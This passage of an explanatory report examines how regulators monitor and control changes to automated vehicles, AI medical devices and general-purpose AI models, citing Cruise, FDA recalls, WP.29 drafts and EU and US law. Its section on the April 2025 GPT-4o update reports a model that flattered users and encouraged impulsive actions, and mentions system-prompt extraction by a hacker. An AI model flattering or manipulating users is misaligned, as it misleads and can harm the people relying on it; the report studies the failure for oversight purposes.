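Under recall law, an American carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and fix the defect free of charge, whether the repair is a software download or a new brake hose. Downloads fix cars much faster than workshop repairs do, and far fewer owners miss them.

Somebody still has to check that the new software works. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States because its Autopilot assistance did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and sent them an update with stronger warnings. NHTSA opened a new investigation in April 2024 after crashes involving updated cars. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

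In a later case, robotaxis broke the law without hitting anyone. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's vehicles had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Some of these incidents happened after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. Waymo filed a recall that December. NHTSA's crash order does not cover illegal passing without a collision, so the cameras on the buses monitored this problem better than the federal system did.

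### The suspension of Cruise's permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had California permits to run driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but also hit her. It stopped and then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7 mph (11 km/h).

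The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and had not detected that she was under the car. Pulling out of traffic seriously worsened the crash, although it is normally a sensible way to reduce risk after a collision, and safety rules for automated cars encourage something similar.

Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended at the first stop and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that connection problems had probably interrupted the video and that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it.

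On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars throughout the country.

NHTSA also received incomplete information. Cruise's written reports under the crash order left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty. In a settlement with federal prosecutors, it also admitted that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. At the time, the order required companies to first report such a severe crash within one day. NHTSA has since removed that deadline, and companies now have five days.

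In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Under the zero-failure rule, Cruise would have needed 30 million miles without such a crash just to show that the rate was below one per 10 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver, so ordinary testing could easily have missed the fault. An analyst who asked what the car would do with a person underneath it might have found it.

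California could act fast because it had issued permits for a fleet that one company controlled. Suspending a permit would not have kept the cars off the road if they had belonged to thousands of private owners. The state based its decision as much on how candid Cruise had been as on how its cars drove. A company can recover from one bad crash, but monitoring depends on the company's reports, and a regulator that no longer believes them has little else to go on. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

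The case also raised a question for WP.29 about what should happen after an automated car stops itself. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, asks what the maker should then record and report, and whether the function should be switched off. The drafters have also postponed deciding how to treat a collision that results partly from where the car stopped.

### Adverse-event reports on AI-enabled devices

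American device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would probably lead to death or serious injury if they happened again. The FDA collects these reports in a public database called MAUDE.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports in this database from 2010 to 2023 to a sample of 823 cleared devices that use machine learning. A few products accounted for the great majority of the reports, so most of the devices had none. Many reports also lacked basic information.

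There may be few reports because the devices are very safe, or because of how the database is designed. If our X-ray reader crashes and shows a blank screen, a radiologist knows that it has malfunctioned. But it can also miss a faint pneumonia without malfunctioning, because it is an imperfect detector. The radiologist may miss the pneumonia too, and if the patient comes back a week later, nobody may think of the software. Babic and colleagues point out that the reporting system is badly suited to problems such as a change in the patient population, which makes a model less accurate without breaking it.

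Even an attentive hospital would struggle to report a gradual decline, such as the X-ray reader's fall from 94 to 91 per cent, because an adverse-event report describes a single case.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because a company or the FDA has concluded that something was wrong. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) covers 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6 per cent, had been recalled, 182 times in total. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

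Early recalls suggest that the review before sale missed faults that ordinary use soon revealed. Lee and colleagues also found that recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation, meaning tests on patients or their data. This supports asking for such tests. It doesn't prove that the tests prevent recalls, because companies that run them may also be more careful in other ways.

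Listed companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls. Pressure to launch quickly might explain some of this. Larger companies also tend to sell more units, and a device used in 2,000 hospitals has many more chances to show a fault than a device used in only three. As with NHTSA's crash data, nobody can calculate a meaningful rate without knowing how much people use each product.

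### Measuring accuracy in hospitals

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. It asked which measures to use, where the data should come from, what should trigger a closer look, and how doctors' use of a device affects the results. The agency was particularly concerned about drift, in which changes in patients, equipment or medical practice reduce a model's accuracy. The request for information did not propose new duties for makers.

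One difficulty is finding out whether the product's answer was right. Hospitals usually follow up the images that the X-ray reader marks, so they discover false alarms. They have less reason to recheck unmarked images, which contain the missed cases.

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 500 show pneumonia. The reader detects 94 per cent of those and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the others. About 9,055 images stay unmarked, and 30 of them show pneumonia. If radiologists recheck a random 500 of the unmarked images, they should expect to find one or two missed cases. If sensitivity fell to 88 per cent, the number of misses would double, and they should expect to find three or four. With numbers this small, chance could easily hide the change.

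Pooling results from 50 hospitals would reveal it if they all ran the same version and agreed on what counts as pneumonia. Hospitals could also recheck the images that the reader almost marked, where misses are more likely, but that would not reveal cases it missed with high confidence. Radiologists would have to be paid for either check. The maker has the clearest duty to pay them, although it has the least to gain from evidence that its product performs poorly.

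### Who finds the problem, and how soon

Outsiders detected many of the problems in the vehicle cases. A university exposed Volkswagen, another agency told California about the dragging, and a school district counted how often vehicles passed its buses. Each had evidence that the company did not control. A duty to report is still useful, partly because a false report is easier to punish than a bad design, but it works best when the company knows that someone else may have independent evidence.

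Monitoring is good at revealing dramatic failures that people can see and connect with the product, even when those failures are too rare for testing to find. It is much worse at revealing small increases in ordinary errors, which may harm more people in total. When software fails to mark a patient's pneumonia, for example, there is no recording of the error as there may be of a car crash. Detecting an increase in errors like this requires checking a random sample of results against reliable answers. Neither crash reports nor MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, does that.

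Frequent updates make the task harder because each version has little time to build up a record. A maker can learn more in that time by first giving an update to a randomly chosen half of the fleet and comparing the two halves over the same weeks. Weather and traffic would then affect both versions equally. This would not solve the problem of rare crashes, but it would show whether hard braking or driver takeovers had become more common before the other half received the update. Regulation 171 requires separate figures for significant changes, but only in a report that may arrive a year later.

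## Systems that learn in use or have no single purpose

Frequent updates leave regulators little time to judge each version of a product. A product that learns in use changes even without a new release, and each copy may come to behave differently from the one regulators tested. Software without a clearly limited set of uses is also hard to test, because nobody can list everything the test should cover.

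### One car learning alone

A carmaker can let its cars learn in two ways. It can collect recordings from the whole fleet, retrain its network centrally, test the result and send every car the same release. Or it can let each car adjust its own network to the conditions it drives in. A car in northern Norway would then adapt to snow and one in Seville to low sun, and no engineer would have checked either of the adjusted networks.

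WP.29's working party on automated vehicles briefly discussed AI in February 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021). Russia's expert argued that AI was simply software, so it needed no design requirements of its own, and that verifying its performance was impossible. The suppliers' association CLEPA disagreed that verification was impossible, citing black-box testing and statistical methods, but it saw a regulatory problem with continuous learning in individual cars. The working party ran out of time to discuss the matter further.

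CLEPA was right to separate the two cases, because statistical methods need many kilometres driven by the same software. If each car drives 1,000 kilometres a month without a failure, the 3/*n* rule gives very different results for one car and for a fleet.

| | Distance in a month | Failures that a clean month rules out |
|---|---|---|
| One car with its own network | 1,000 km | More than one in 333 km |
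| 100,000 cars on one release | 100 million km | More than one in 33 million km |

The car that learns alone has also changed again by the end of the month, so even this weak result applies only to an earlier version of its network.

In June 2024 WP.29 adopted guidance that bears on both kinds of learning. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), it recommends that software updates from AI functions "shall not significantly modify" certified functions unless certification resumes. The text began as a draft resolution, but the working party renamed it a guidance document to reflect its maturity. A carmaker can apply this advice to a fleet release by comparing the new version with the certified one. A car that learns alone would have to detect for itself that its driving had changed significantly, then stop learning until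 an authority had examined it.

Software identifiers would also lose much of their use. Under Regulation 156, the maker keeps checksums of the software covered by each identifier. If a car changes its own network through learning, the checksum no longer matches, and an inspector cannot easily distinguish learning from tampering. After a crash, the only copy of the network that caused it might be in the wrecked car.

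### The price of a locked model

Medical regulators face the same choice. The FDA will consider change plans that include continuous learning, but AI-enabled devices on the US market were still locked in late 2024, and there is no public sign that this has changed.

iLet Dosing Decision Software, which the FDA cleared for use with a glucose monitor and an insulin pump, may be the closest thing to an exception. It starts from the patient's body weight and then adapts its doses to that person as readings come in. But its rules for adapting stay the same, so an assessor can test them on many simulated patients before anyone uses the device. A neural network that retrains itself has no such short list of rules.

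A locked model cannot adapt to changes at a hospital or to differences between hospitals. Suppose a hospital with 500 pneumonia patients a year buys a new scanner, and the X-ray reader's sensitivity drops from 94 to 88 per cent. The reader now misses 60 patients a year instead of 30. If the maker needs six months to collect images, retrain the network and release it, the reader will miss about 15 extra cases in that time at that hospital alone. A reader that adapted by itself might recover within weeks. A single release must also serve both a children's hospital and one full of elderly smokers, and may not be the best possible version for either.

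Nobody knows how large this disadvantage is in practice, because there is no authorised self-adapting reader to compare with. The FDA acknowledges that the retrospective and static tests used to evaluate many AI-enabled devices are not designed to predict how the devices will behave in changing conditions, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*.

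But a device that learns from its users may also learn the wrong thing. Suppose the reader adjusts itself whenever a radiologist corrects it. In a year with 10,000 images, it wrongly marks 475 healthy patients and misses 30 sick ones. Radiologists look at every marked image, so they correct all 475 false alarms, but they might notice only ten of the missed cases. The reader then receives 475 corrections for marking an image it shouldn't have and ten for failing to mark one it should have. It could easily start to mark fewer images and miss more pneumonia, while the doctors, who see fewer false alarms, think it has improved.

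In June 2026, Canada asked a WP.29 group to cover another danger for vehicles, "catastrophic forgetting" (GlobalAutoRegs). A network trained on new examples can lose abilities it had before. The Norwegian car might get better in snow and worse in bright sun, and its owner might not notice until summer.

It would help if the device trained a copy of itself overnight and switched to the copy only if it passed an automatic test. But a nightly test means 365 attempts a year. In the earlier pass-mark example, a version exactly at the minimum sensitivity had a 2 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, at least one such version would almost certainly pass within a year. The maker would need a steady supply of new test cases. A single hospital cannot provide this, because with 500 pneumonia patients a year it would take almost ten months to collect one set of 400.

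For these reasons, a sequence of locked releases is the better choice for most products, at least while makers can release them quickly. Most of the benefit of learning comes from the data, and a maker can use data from every hospital without letting each device change on its own. The case for local learning is stronger where people differ greatly and the device gets prompt, reliable feedback. Insulin dosing meets both conditions, and glucose readings show within hours how well a dose worked.

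### Driving with one network

A locked model can still be hard to assess. In a conventional automated car, one part of the software detects objects, another predicts how they will move, and a third plans a path. If the car hits a cyclist, engineers can check whether the first part detected her. An end-to-end system uses a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera images to driving decisions.

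GlobalAutoRegs has summarised a paper on such systems that Japan presented to WP.29's drafters in October 2026. Japan credits the systems with responding flexibly to traffic and with lower costs, because they depend less on high-definition maps. It is concerned that people can see little of how the system reaches a decision and that errors are hard to reproduce or trace.

Engineers normally confirm a repair by recreating the conditions of the failure and checking that it no longer happens. But a car's neural network may respond differently to tiny changes in light or timing, so a staged repeat of a crash may not reproduce it. Suppose the car fails on average once in every 200 near-identical approaches to a junction. An engineer who repeats the approach 100 times has a 61 per cent chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of never seeing the failure. After a repair, the engineer would need about 600 approaches without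 a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate had fallen.

Recorded drives are also less useful for testing an end-to-end system. A company can run a pedestrian detector on old camera footage and count the misses. But if an end-to-end system brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the rest of the footage no longer matches what the system's cameras would see. The company therefore needs a simulator that generates new images in response to the car's movements, and someone has to show that those images are realistic enough.

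Makers can train the network to display the objects it has detected alongside its driving decisions. Investigators can inspect this display, but it doesn't prove that the network used those objects when it steered. A cyclist could appear on the screen without having influenced the vehicle's path.

Japan proposed that the drafters identify the main issues, then discuss them, including whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments. This process is slow, given that Dutch drivers already use the technology under a provisional approval, but it avoids writing a rule around one company's design.

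### Authorities without a frame of reference

Britain and Germany had described a broader gap in March 2025, when they proposed a WP.29 group on AI. They wrote that manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, while approval authorities and technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how companies developed the AI (GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025)). WP.29 set up the group, initially with a one-year plan.

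The group's draft covers end-to-end systems and sorts risks by whether they arise in the system as a whole, its specification, the model and its training, the data, the testing, or operation on the road. For each risk, it gives examples of good practice. An assessor who has never audited a machine-learning company could use the draft as a list of questions, such as how the company noticed that its training images no longer resembled real streets.

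The group's members disagree about how far the draft should go. Germany and Japan proposed recommended requirements for datasets, test thresholds and checks throughout a vehicle's life. The American carmakers' council AAPC wanted neutral, factual statements that would not pre-empt regulation, and the United States marked parts of the draft as outside the group's remit. CITA, which represents vehicle inspection bodies, wanted inspectors to have standard access to software versions, event logs and signs of the AI system's condition while the car is in use.

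The AI informal group had not finished the draft by June 2026 and asked for until June 2027 to deliver it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026). WP.29 granted another year. In July the chairs offered to help rework the text because of "structural shortcomings" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Even when finished, the reference document will contain guiding questions rather than pass marks. Sweden pointed out in March 2026 that someone would eventually have to clarify how authorities and technical services should assess AI. Until someone does, each authority has to develop its own method, as the RDW did for Tesla.

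### The Dutch proposal

The Netherlands proposed a different approach at the group's October 2026 session in Tokyo. Carmakers would run an AI management system alongside their systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the AI management system would cover data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring on the road, and would draw on existing industry standards. Regulators could then avoid writing AI test procedures for each product, and carmakers would not need a new approval for each model update.

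The proposal is attractive if a maker retrains its network every month. An authority that struggles to interpret a network might still be able to judge whether the company keeps its test data separate, investigates failures and can withdraw a bad release. The proposal would also settle whether every retraining invalidates the old test results, which Regulation 156 leaves open.

However, relying on the company's procedures would mean that the authority no longer reviews the product when it changes. The retrained lane keeping network from the earlier example improved on average but missed twice as many vehicles at night. A company with excellent procedures could still release it if those procedures did not include a separate test in the dark. The FDA tried a similar approach in its precertification pilot, replacing product review with trust in the company. The pilot ended without showing that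 well-run companies make safer software.

The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 guidance, which calls for recertification after a significant change to a certified function. As a compromise, makers could release model updates freely as long as the car passes a fixed set of tests held by the technical service, but would need a new approval when the car gains an ability or enters new surroundings. This would keep some product-specific testing, which the Dutch proposal is meant to avoid, but the tests would not need to depend on how the network works.

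### Medical software that can talk about anything

An automated car has one job, and the X-ray reader's intended use can be stated in one sentence. Every instrument for regulating medical devices depends on that sentence: the choice of predicate, the test cases and the limits of a change plan. The intended use of a generative AI product, which produces text or images on request, is harder to state. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that such tools may accept open-ended inputs, perform several subtasks and answer similar prompts differently.

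The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI at its first meeting in November 2024. At its second meeting, held in 2025 on digital mental health devices, experts worried about people who turn to unregulated chatbots for support. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told the panel that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users said they had used one for mental health.

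These chatbots largely escape FDA review because their makers do not sell them for a medical purpose. The same model could therefore be part of a regulated device in one app and an unregulated product in another, even if a user asks both the same question. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient wants more oversight of chatbots however companies market them. This would protect more people, but the FDA would have to regulate chatbots by how people use them instead of by the purpose their makers state.

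A maker that states a narrow purpose still has to keep the software within it. Suppose a diabetes assistant stays within its intended use in 99.9 per cent of its replies. If each reply carries the same independent risk, about 2 per cent of 20-reply conversations will include at least one reply outside that use (1 − 0.999²⁰). The figure would probably be higher for frightened patients who keep asking for a diagnosis.

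### Has the FDA authorised one?

After the FDA published a discussion paper on the subject in August 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. This appears to conflict with a June 2026 announcement by the company UpDoc, which called its product the first FDA-cleared platform of its kind and said it used patient-facing large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

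UpDoc's app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients can report glucose readings by voice or text, and the app tells them what dose to take under their doctor's plan. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* does not mention a language model. It describes a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service", and lists no clinical studies. The predicate, the existing device to which the app was compared, was an older insulin-dosing system.

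Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) concludes that the language model most likely handles the conversation while fixed, doctor-configured rules calculate the dose. The consultancy was not certain that the June announcement referred to the December 2025 clearance, but the law firm Steptoe, in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, treats both as concerning the same product and describes its design the same way. The spokesperson and the company may therefore both be right, if the FDA reviewed the product as a dose calculator and regarded the conversation as a way of entering data.

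This design prevents the language model from inventing a dose, but the model can still pass the wrong number to the calculator. If a patient says her glucose is "one eighteen" and the app records 180, the calculator will correctly compute a dose for 180. A sensible app would repeat the number and ask her to confirm it.

UpDoc also has an authorised change plan. It allows new languages, insulin products, dosing features and ways of entering data, as long as the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. Updates must pass all their software tests. None of the plan's six categories mentions replacing a language model, so UpDoc would presumably have to use the ordinary threshold to decide whether such a change needs a new 510(k).

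Other companies have reached the market by narrowing what their products do. In September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which is built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The product only detects and locates suspected abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Software that writes whole radiology reports has not got as far. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced in late November that one such product had received a designation that speeds up its dealings with the agency but does not allow its sale.

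The FDA's TEMPO pilot also lets some companies gather data from real use before authorisation, exempting them from the usual review while they do so. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

### Examining software like a doctor

FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the paper in detail.

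The paper proposes ranking each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital would rank high, even though the software only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking.

Since nobody can test every conversation, the FDA suggests a "competency-based" assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. The product would first undergo standard tests of ten abilities, including recognising emergencies, staying within its purpose, calculating doses and working equally well for different groups. It could fail by refusing too much or too little, and sending every patient to an emergency department would count as harm. Clinicians would then check it under more realistic conditions, for example by running it on real cases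 without showing its answers to the staff treating the patients. Not every product would need a prospective clinical study.

The comparison with doctors is limited because a model may get a difficult case right and an easy one wrong, whereas an examiner can reasonably assume that a student who can explain a difficult case recognises an easy one. The tests for a model therefore need many ordinary cases as well as hard ones, worded in the many ways that patients speak.

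The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The maker might repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to such makers, strongly supports this exchange and makes the fair point that a study before sale captures only one version of a product that keeps changing. But the patients who use the product first would bear more of the risk, and Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors do not always keep their products working well. A regulator that accepts the exchange would need the power to stop sales quickly if the reviews go badly.

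### When someone else changes the model

Many device makers build on a model that another company runs. The FDA proposes to assess the finished product as patients will use it, not the underlying model alone. But the model's developer may replace the model without any change to the device maker's own code, and the device maker might not know. Innolitics had earlier suggested rerunning a fixed test every night to catch such changes. This would detect a large shift within a day but could miss a small one that affected few patients.

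The discussion paper raises the question of how change control should work in this situation. It suggests a voluntary master file, in which a model developer would confidentially give the FDA information about the model's design, training data and known failures in health care, along with commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with permission, but would still have to show that their own products were safe and effective.

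The FDA recognises that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" any of this, since medical devices are a small part of their business. A device maker has a more direct remedy if it can get a contract that keeps the old version available until it has tested the new one. It then receives a sequence of locked releases instead of unannounced changes, but only for as long as the developer is willing to run the old model.

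The FDA received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Draft guidance on generative AI is among its top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

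## What present law requires when a general-purpose AI model changes

A medical device maker answers to the FDA for its product, but the company whose language model runs inside the device is subject to different laws. These laws cover general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, translate and do many other tasks. None of them requires an authority to approve a model before release or after a change. They mostly require the developer to assess certain risks and report on them, and they leave the developer much of the decision about which changes trigger these duties.

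### Six ways to change a released model

A developer can change how its product behaves without touching the model's weights, another name for its parameters.

| Change | Example | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Training a chatbot on users' ratings of its answers | Yes |
| New instructions | Adding a line to the system prompt, the hidden text a model receives before each conversation | No |
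| New tools | Letting the model browse the web or run programs | No |
| New safeguards | Loosening a filter that blocks dangerous requests | No, if the filter is separate from the model |
| More computing per answer | Letting the model reason for ten minutes instead of one | No |
| Routing | Sending more questions to a smaller, cheaper model | No, but some users get a different model |

Carmakers keep checksums of approved software, but a similar checksum of a language model's weights would reliably reveal only the first kind of change in the table.

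The other kinds can matter just as much. Suppose a model solves a difficult programming problem in 30 per cent of attempts, and running the program shows whether it works. If the developer runs ten independent attempts instead of one, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. Attempts by the same model tend to fail in similar ways, so the real gain would be smaller, but it could still be large.

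A change in how a product routes questions between models can make it worse even if the models stay the same. If a large model gets 2 per cent of questions wrong and a small one gets 6 per cent wrong, splitting the questions equally gives an error rate of 4 per cent. If the company is short of computing power and sends 90 per cent of the questions to the small model, the rate rises to 5.6 per cent.

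### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with an updated version. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the events in unusual detail. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

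The cause appears to have been a combination of changes. In training, the model writes answers, receives scores from several reward signals and becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how memory and newer data were used. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The FDA asks device makers to assess planned changes together to catch such problems.

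OpenAI had run several checks before the release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Subjects such as maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, but also questions about suicide or health | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |
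| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it felt "slightly" off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good figures despite the testers' unease. The user trial was particularly unlikely to catch the fault because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the training had rewarded, and people who enjoy flattery will give it a thumbs-up in a trial too.

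OpenAI's published model specification already discouraged sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025). But OpenAI had no release test for it. Fortune also reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts used before and after the rollback, and found differences that could have contributed to the flattery. OpenAI blamed training. Outsiders could not easily separate the two causes, because OpenAI had changed both the prompt and the weights within a few days.

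OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it did not actively announce it, and its release notes gave too little detail about the changes. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release and publish the known limitations of smaller updates. These promises were voluntary, and no law at the time required OpenAI to get permission for the update.

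### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, based on their use, and another for general-purpose models. The systems it treats as high-risk include software that ranks job applicants and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. For many high-risk uses, the provider does this assessment itself.

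Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the system goes on sale or into use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if the current user keeps using the system and nobody intends to sell the new version.

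Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants by their CVs. If it starts using the software to decide which employees to dismiss, the purpose has changed. Retraining the software to rank applicants better doesn't change the purpose, but the company still has to check whether the new version meets requirements such as accuracy. As with the X-ray reader, the company could miss a problem if it measures only average performance.

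Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. The German engineering association VDE summarises the exception without limiting it to systems that learn in use. The definition in Article 3(23) supports that broader reading, since it excludes planned changes to any system. A provider that retrains a locked model every month could therefore also benefit from the exception.

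This is similar to an American change control plan, but the provider may face less scrutiny. The FDA has to see the planned changes in advance, whereas no outside body does if the provider carries out its own conformity assessment.

These rules do not apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026), and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updates.

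### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. A provider must document its model and keep the documentation up to date. If the model carries "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

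The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set out who is responsible when another company modifies a model. That company becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used in the original training.

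The modifier may not know how much computing the original developer used. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a modifier that cannot estimate the figure should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, this substitute threshold is about 30 times lower than the threshold based on the actual figure, which is 10²⁶.

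Ordinary adaptation falls far below either number. If a company tunes that model for hospital work with 10²² operations, it uses one ten-thousandth of the true threshold. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few current modifications will reach a third of the computing used to train the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its own modification, so it does not have to document the whole model.

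The threshold is easy to apply but is a poor measure of risk. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take very little computing, and giving it a new tool takes no training at all. The Commission could in principle still find a change below the threshold significant, because Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes the figure as an indicative criterion. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as exceptional for a modifier to become a provider and ties this to the one-third figure, so most companies will probably rely on that figure.

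No such threshold applies to the original developer. Orrick explains that anything the developer does to its own model is part of that model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A developer therefore cannot shed its duties by renaming an update, but however much further training it does, it also never has to start again as if with a new product.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to setting a change threshold for the original developer. Companies may sign it to show how they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory whose model carries systemic risk sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable.

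The signatory must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples include material changes in what the model can do through further training, additional tools or more computing per answer. The Code therefore covers changes that can make a model more dangerous without altering its weights. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

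Signatories must also send updated reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed. These reports could reveal a gradual shift that no single model update made obvious. But the developer still judges whether a change is material, and does not need the AI Office's consent to release the changed model.

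The Code also has limited legal force. The Commission presents it as comparable to harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU recognises for proving compliance. But according to the European Parliament's briefing, only harmonised standards give a company a legal presumption that it complies. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

### Three American states with the same trigger

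California, New York and Illinois have passed closely related laws on frontier models, which all three define as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed this figure today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws cover developers anywhere in the world if people in those states can use their models.

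The total includes any further training by the developer. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and each update takes another 4 × 10²⁴. Two updates bring the total to 9.8 × 10²⁵. A third brings it to 1.02 × 10²⁶, and the model becomes a frontier model. Small changes add up, as they do under the FDA's test for a new 510(k), but the states count computing rather than effects on safety.

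California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report covers matters such as languages, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

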